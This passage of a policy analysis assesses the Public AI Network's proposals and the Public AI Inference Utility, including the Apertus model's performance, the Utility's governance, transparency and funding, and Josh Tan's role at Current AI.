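Leicht warns that his chip figures could be off by a lot and defends only the order of magnitude. In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), he expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The Brookings report reaches a similar scale using a different method. It estimates that even a narrower effort on AI for factories and infrastructure would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions.

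None of this counts against the $150,000 pilot, which would test whether a few labs can work together and whether anyone wants their product. But Tan and colleagues also write that a consortium with state backing would "immediately become a global contender" among frontier labs, and the pilot gives no reason to believe that. Their $2 billion figure is for a leading model, and a lab would cost more. As Leicht explains, a lab also needs computing for experiments, for later stages of training and for the AI agents that do much of its work.

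Leicht also sees little point in a lab that is always a few months behind the frontier. If the US kept its best models to itself, the lab's models would be no substitute, and the lab could no longer learn by studying the American ones. If the US keeps selling access, importing models is cheaper than making them. But access can also be interrupted temporarily, as it was in June 2026, and an adequate domestic model would then keep hospitals and ministries running. Leicht grants that such models are useful where the frontier doesn't matter and would encourage companies to build them, but he doesn't think they solve the strategic problem.

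### Whether models are becoming commodities

Tan and colleagues assume that language models are turning into commodities, products so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. In late 2026 this is true of models for much ordinary work, but much less true of the most capable models. Brookings reports that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier are available at very low cost. Leicht argues that the lead of the most capable models matters strategically and economically, and that the coding agents inside the top labs help those labs pull further ahead.

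The assumption helps the plan's first stage, because cheap open models let the Company start without training a model. But it hurts the second stage, because paying for another model of the same quality becomes harder to justify. Brookings advises middle powers not to duplicate open models for symbolic reasons. The brief notes that many private companies are giving up on pre-training and calls this an opening in the market, but they could just as easily be giving up because pre-training is unprofitable.

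Tan and colleagues could reply that governments should pay because profits are low. A model that many people can reuse may be worth far more to society than its maker can earn from it. That is a good argument for public funding, but low profits also make their goal of a commercially successful company harder to reach. A public model no better than a free Chinese one could still be worth funding if a country wants to know what went into it and be sure of a successor. Those assurances are probably worth most in government, health care and infrastructure.

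### Whether the public sector can do it

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, doubts that the public sector can build its own version of what the AI industry has built. He is criticizing the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, rather than the Network, but much of his criticism applies to both. He calls the idea of affordable, mission-driven AI staff absurd, because people with those skills can earn far more in industry. He also says that most of the money in a full public system would go into duplicating data centers and models, and little into the public-interest applications that advocates describe. Finally, he argues that an AI company can move abroad if it dislikes the rules, unlike a water company, which has to stay near its customers.

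The Public AI Company avoids part of this objection because it would be a partnership with private firms, have commercial managers, and use supercomputers that governments are already buying. Lockwood himself favors partnerships and credits them for the success of American public supercomputing. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), writing from outside the Network, are also more optimistic about resources. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they argue that pooled computing in Europe and other middle powers would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. The two groups are not entirely separate, since co-author Yoshua Bengio also commented on the Airbus brief.

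Pay remains the hardest part. Many of those 87 researchers may already work in American labs and would have to be persuaded to leave. Leicht budgets $5–8 million a year for each of about 150 senior researchers. The Airbus brief acknowledges a pay gap but has no plan to close it. Lockwood's criticism applies more strongly to the white paper, which expresses hope that public projects will attract and train a generation of technologists but doesn't discuss what they would cost.

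### What European governments have done

European governments are spending more on AI, though not in the way Tan and his co-authors proposed. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centers. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion in public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. The Airbus brief presents the Company as a complement to this program, which provides computers but no shared organization that would use them to build and sell models. There is no public sign that any government has moved to found such an organization.

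Brookings suggests using government purchasing instead of relying on new funds. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and a commitment to spend a fixed share of some categories on shared AI products would give a new supplier early orders like those Airbus had. Tan and colleagues mention such commitments too, but Brookings makes them central. Purchasing looks more practical than new funds because the money is already budgeted, though trade rules limit how far governments can favor particular suppliers.

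In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* (November 2026), Luca Cominassi and Bani argue that Europe's recent measures secure computing capacity without settling what purposes it should serve. Cominassi is a Public AI Fellow at Metagov, but the two wrote in their own names. They praise ALIA, Spain's publicly funded family of models, as proof of what public money can build, and want French and Italian voters to have a say in the 2027 national elections on who controls such systems.

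Foreign-policy institutes have also taken up cooperation between middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) urges Britain to help advance it. The institute is part of the Network through Krasodomski, but the loss of access to American models that summer had already given governments a much more pressing reason to consider the idea than any white paper could.

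## The Public AI Inference Utility as a working test

One small part of the plan that Tan and his co-authors proposed already exists, although no government has founded the lab they called for. Since September 2025, the Public AI Inference Utility has let people use models from public institutions for free on a website. It tests whether a real service can meet the Network's definition of public AI, and whether anyone will use it.

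### Why free downloads are not enough

Before most people can use a downloaded language model, someone has to pay for inference, post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant), web search, other tools and an interface. Companies often keep the post-training, tools and interface private even when they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters). In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent, Elkins and Sahlgren compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalog is so large that visitors must hire a private guide. They add that when many separate hosts run a model, users' questions and ratings, which could help improve it, are scattered among the hosts.

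They support this with download figures from late May 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million downloads a month. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 2-7B had 29,000. So publishing everything about a model, as the makers of OLMo do, isn't enough to bring users. But the figures don't show that a lack of hosting caused the gap. Llama had a famous company behind it, and automated systems can download the same model many times.

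Tan and his co-authors also answer five objections. One is that the market already works. They reply that companies can withdraw their cheap chatbots, that outsiders can't audit them, and that some people get poor service. Their example of poor service is ChatGPT's performance in Swedish and other Nordic languages, which AI Sweden built GPT-SW3 to handle. That gap was unlikely to last, since companies want Swedish customers too.

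Others think open source will win if people are patient. Tan and his co-authors reply that rich companies trained all the strongest open models and may stop releasing them. Regulation, the third alternative, can prevent harm but can't guarantee that anyone builds a usable service. Tan and his co-authors concede that critics have a valid concern about public bodies being slow, open to capture by special interests and unable to attract talent, but they point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as counterexamples. None of those had to win users from a free commercial rival, as a public chatbot does.

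The remaining objection is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply, so a public layer would only add bureaucracy. Tan and his co-authors answer that commercial hosting is short-lived and its terms can change. They want public money to support existing hosts and projects rather than replace them, much as a French public supercomputer supported the open model BLOOM. Their answer is good only if public hosting proves more dependable than commercial hosting.

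### How the Utility works

The Utility runs models that public laboratories train. The first were Apertus, from the Swiss institutions EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center CSCS, and SEA-LION v4, from AI Singapore. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* invites other laboratories to join and offers to handle the website, the connection for software developers, the search for donated computers and the publicity. Public AI gives priority to models with a clear national or scientific identity, government backing and a "news hook".

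*How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes how a request travels through the part of the service that runs on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Tan co-wrote it with two AWS employees and one Intel employee.

1. A user types a question on the chat website, or a developer's program sends one through an API, a connection between programs.
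2. An Amazon service checks who the user is.
3. A router sends the request to a server that is running the chosen model.
4. An Amazon filter blocks prohibited topics, and the answer goes back to the user.

The wider system can also send requests to partners' computers in other countries. Users mostly see an ordinary chatbot with a choice of models, but Public AI has added some national features. Switzerland and Singapore each have their own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and an experimental collection of documents the model can consult. The chatbot also has web search and a Swiss German plugin. Users could see from a small line of text when Amazon's Zurich servers handled a conversation.

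Tan was the Utility's lead maintainer at launch, and the research engineer Joseph Low was its technical lead. Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* (2025) lists Metagov Inc., a US nonprofit, as the Utility's legal operator and gives the Network no role. Grants came from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, but the Utility has not published the amounts.

Partners donate the computing power. A September 2025 newsletter from Public AI gives the number of these partners as six but lists seven: AWS, Exoscale, AI Singapore, Cudo Compute, CSCS, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre. The launch press release from Public AI (2025) and a June 2026 version of the home page, Public AI's *Try Apertus*, name all of these except Jülich. The Utility's team later described sending traffic to Jülich, so it did take part,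 and seven is the better count for that autumn. The newsletter's "six" was probably left over from before Jülich joined.

### The launch and the first year

The Utility opened on 2 September 2025, the day the Swiss institutions released Apertus. The Swiss telecom Swisscom offered the model to its business customers, while the Utility served people outside Switzerland, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The Swiss developers had approached the Utility's team only about six weeks earlier. The team reported more than 15,000 users, 300 developers and 40 volunteers in the first week.

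Two weeks later the Utility became an official inference provider on Hugging Face, so developers could call Apertus from the page where they would otherwise download it. Hugging Face (2025) announced that this access was free for the time being. Developers who signed up with the Utility directly could make up to 20 requests a minute for free.

Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Amazon supplied the Utility with three groups of eight AI chips in Zurich, worth about $124,000 in credits over three months. The team sized them for about 2,500 simultaneous users, half the peak it attributed to Meta's Llama 3 launch. At the same rate, a year of that capacity would cost about $500,000, which is very little for a government but a lot for a small nonprofit.

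After November 2025, the team began moving smaller models to Amazon servers with ordinary Intel processors, which are cheaper than AI chips. These servers have since hosted the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the European model EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus still needs AI chips. The post claims that the Amazon credits lasted far longer than expected, but it also describes the end of November, three months after the launch, as "after the credits".

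It is harder to tell how many people kept using the service. Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), notes from a volunteers' call that Tan joined, gives 1,534 active users but describes the number as not very reliable. It also mentions about 2,800 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and spikes in developer traffic during hackathons in Spain. One participant, who had helped organize a series of Swiss AI events, said most people she talked to had never heard of Public AI.

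In 2026, Jourdan and colleagues reported "thousands of active users daily" and thousands at once at peak times. Their post is partly marketing for Amazon and Intel and gives no exact numbers. The November count is consistent with theirs if it covered only people online at that moment, but not if it covered everyone who had used the service that month. Either way, the Utility has attracted users, but far too few to put competitive pressure on ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions.

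### How good Apertus is

Apertus's developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. They published the data, code and training recipe along with the weights. They also removed more than 2.5 million documents because website owners had opted out of AI training, including owners who opted out after others had collected the text.

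In a February 2026 article on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing would have cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the project for six months, and about 80 others contributed. A small rich country could manage a project of this size, particularly if it already owns a supercomputer.

The model's performance is much less impressive. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with more than 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It also trailed OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half its size, by about eight points. Sanders and Schneier place it near GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in 2022. They suggest, by rough extrapolation from other models, that people might still prefer its answers to GPT-5's about a third of the time.

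By late 2026 the comparison with GPT-5 is out of date. The leading companies have since released several stronger generations of models, which now work as agents that finish long software tasks on their own. The Apertus team planned a version 1.5 for spring 2026, with image input and better agentic skills, followed by a larger version 2.0. Its developers plan to train version 2.0 on the same supercomputer, so even a large improvement would probably leave Apertus far behind the best private models.

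Apertus can still be useful. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, reported that a company had used it to answer questions about taxes in Zurich, with links to sources and few invented facts. For a task like this, a model that can look up the right documents may not need to be among the best. But free private chatbots can look up documents too, so most people have little reason to switch unless they care about how their model was made.

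### Apertus against the three features

Apertus does well on public access. Anyone can download it, change it and use it commercially under a standard open license. But most people depend on the Utility or another host for the larger version.

Apertus's record on accountability is mixed. Swiss public institutions pay for it and employ its developers, which gives the public more influence over it than over any private lab. But Sanders and Schneier found that the project is independent of Swiss political institutions by design, and that its scientists don't want to give up authority over it. The developers wrote an eleven-article charter of Swiss values and used another AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to score how well Apertus followed it during training. They then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who agreed with the charter's principles 97% of the time on average. Asking people whether they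 agree with a finished list of uncontroversial principles gives them very little control. The Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind Apertus, plans to develop a broader democratic process for later versions.

The released version of Apertus is close to being a permanent public good, because nobody can recall the copies and other researchers could repeat the training. Future versions depend on continued grants of money and computing time. Supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work with the developers over the longer term. The cooperative could help maintain Apertus, which is work that brings academics few publications and little credit toward tenure.

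SEA-LION is harder to classify as public. Singapore's government-backed team trained the earliest versions from scratch, but v4 consists largely of adapted models from Google and Alibaba, which don't disclose their training data. So the Utility opened with one model that was public from the start and another that rests mostly on private work. The SEA-LION team plans to build a future version on Apertus, which would remove much of this reliance on private work.

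### The Utility against the three features

The chat service is free, which meets the most important part of the access test, but users must be at least 18, and Public AI's terms describe the service as intended for research and education. Public AI also warns people in the terms not to use it for sensitive data, because the database is not encrypted in storage and nobody has formally audited its security. For now, that rules out many of the essential uses the Network has in mind, such as medical or legal advice.

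The Utility is weakest on accountability. Public AI lists "public governance" among its features and says its funding, choice of models and operating principles are fully open. But openness only lets people see decisions, and the Network's definition requires that the public ultimately control them. Metagov can change the service, close an account or refuse a user for any reason. Public AI invites communities to decide on their national system prompts, but users have no formal power over the budget, the choice of models or the people in charge.

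The Utility isn't fully transparent either. Its site advertises that "everything is open source", but according to notes from the November 2025 call, Tan acknowledged that some of the cloud services were not, and the usage dashboard was still private. The team's reasons were understandable, as it was short of time and wanted to protect users' conversations. Claims about where user data is kept also conflict. Jourdan and colleagues write that hosting in Zurich kept it within Swiss jurisdiction, but the Utility's September 2025 terms say it offers no localized storage outside the US, and that autumn it was sending a significant share of requests to Austria and Germany. The Swiss claim may be true of the Zurich servers or of a later arrangement, but not of the whole service at launch.

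Like the commercial hosting that Tan and his co-authors criticize, the Utility is not guaranteed to last. Its terms allow it to stop at any time and promise no minimum level of service. If one donor of computing power left, the team could move requests to another. It has rerouted traffic before, shifting most of it to Zurich for an Amazon event. Losing Amazon would be more serious, because Amazon also provides the login system, database and safety filter in the setup that Jourdan and colleagues describe. The team could rebuild these elsewhere, but probably not without an interruption. If all the donations ended, the models would still be available to download, but the free service would need new money or have to close.

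The Utility relies on a US nonprofit and a US cloud company, which also limits how much independence it can offer other countries. A US order could interrupt the service, as happened with access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it could not take away copies of Apertus that people in other countries already had.

Public AI wants long-term funding for the service to come mainly from state and institutional contributions, with additional income from advertising and paid "Plus" and "Pro" tiers. It would like people to earn these tiers by contributing data, as volunteers contribute to Wikipedia, though it might also sell subscriptions. A trial version already lets users donate a conversation to a public dataset under a license they choose. They can stop donating, but usually can't withdraw conversations that have been published.

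Fees that only cover costs would fit the Network's definition. Advertising is more worrying because it rewards a service for keeping people engaged, a danger Lessig warned about at the Network's launch. The Utility promises not to use personal data for targeted advertising in a section of its terms for residents of five US states, but other advertising would still reward it for keeping people engaged. In February 2026, Sanders and Schneier described advertising, usage fees and subscriptions as options the Utility would explore, although developers were already paying a nominal price.

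### Tan's move to Current AI

Tan now also works for Current AI, a much richer organization with a similar goal. Founded at the Paris summit in February 2025, it aims to build a free public option for AI. By 27 March 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *josh tan* listed him as Current AI's chief technology officer. When Sanders and Schneier interviewed him in November 2025, they identified him only by his work for the Utility, so he probably started at Current AI between those dates.

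It is unclear whether the post is permanent. The Ash Center called him "interim" chief technology officer in July and September 2026, while the Berkman Klein Center's page omitted the word in March and late November. Such biographies often go months without an update, so the difference doesn't prove that his job changed.

Current AI has more than $400 million in commitments, including €100 million from the French government, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026) reports that Current AI's first grants, in June 2026, totaled $3.2 million for four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is less than 1% of the commitments. Current AI also spends money on staff and its own projects, but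 the public option it has promised is still mostly a plan.

The grants pay for datasets in more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI. Current AI has also worked with India's government on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 languages without an internet connection. *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Current AI published a map of open source AI that covers 421 products from 228 organizations in detail.

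Current AI's closest equivalent to the Utility is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot it launched in Geneva that month. Ten organizations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks from open source parts. It runs on Apertus, which Current AI chose after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The chatbot avoids presenting itself as a person, shows which tools it is using and lets users delete all their data with one click. By the end of October, the project had announced a second version in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*.

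EPFL's and The Next Web's accounts of Alpha Chat don't mention the Utility or the Network. EPFL says Current AI and its project partners operate Alpha Chat. The Next Web names only three of the ten contributors, so the Utility could be among the others, but there is no good evidence that it is. The clear connections are Tan and the Swiss model Apertus. Since Alpha Chat and the Utility both offer a free chatbot based on Apertus, they could share computers and engineers, or they could compete for the same donors and fairly small group of users.
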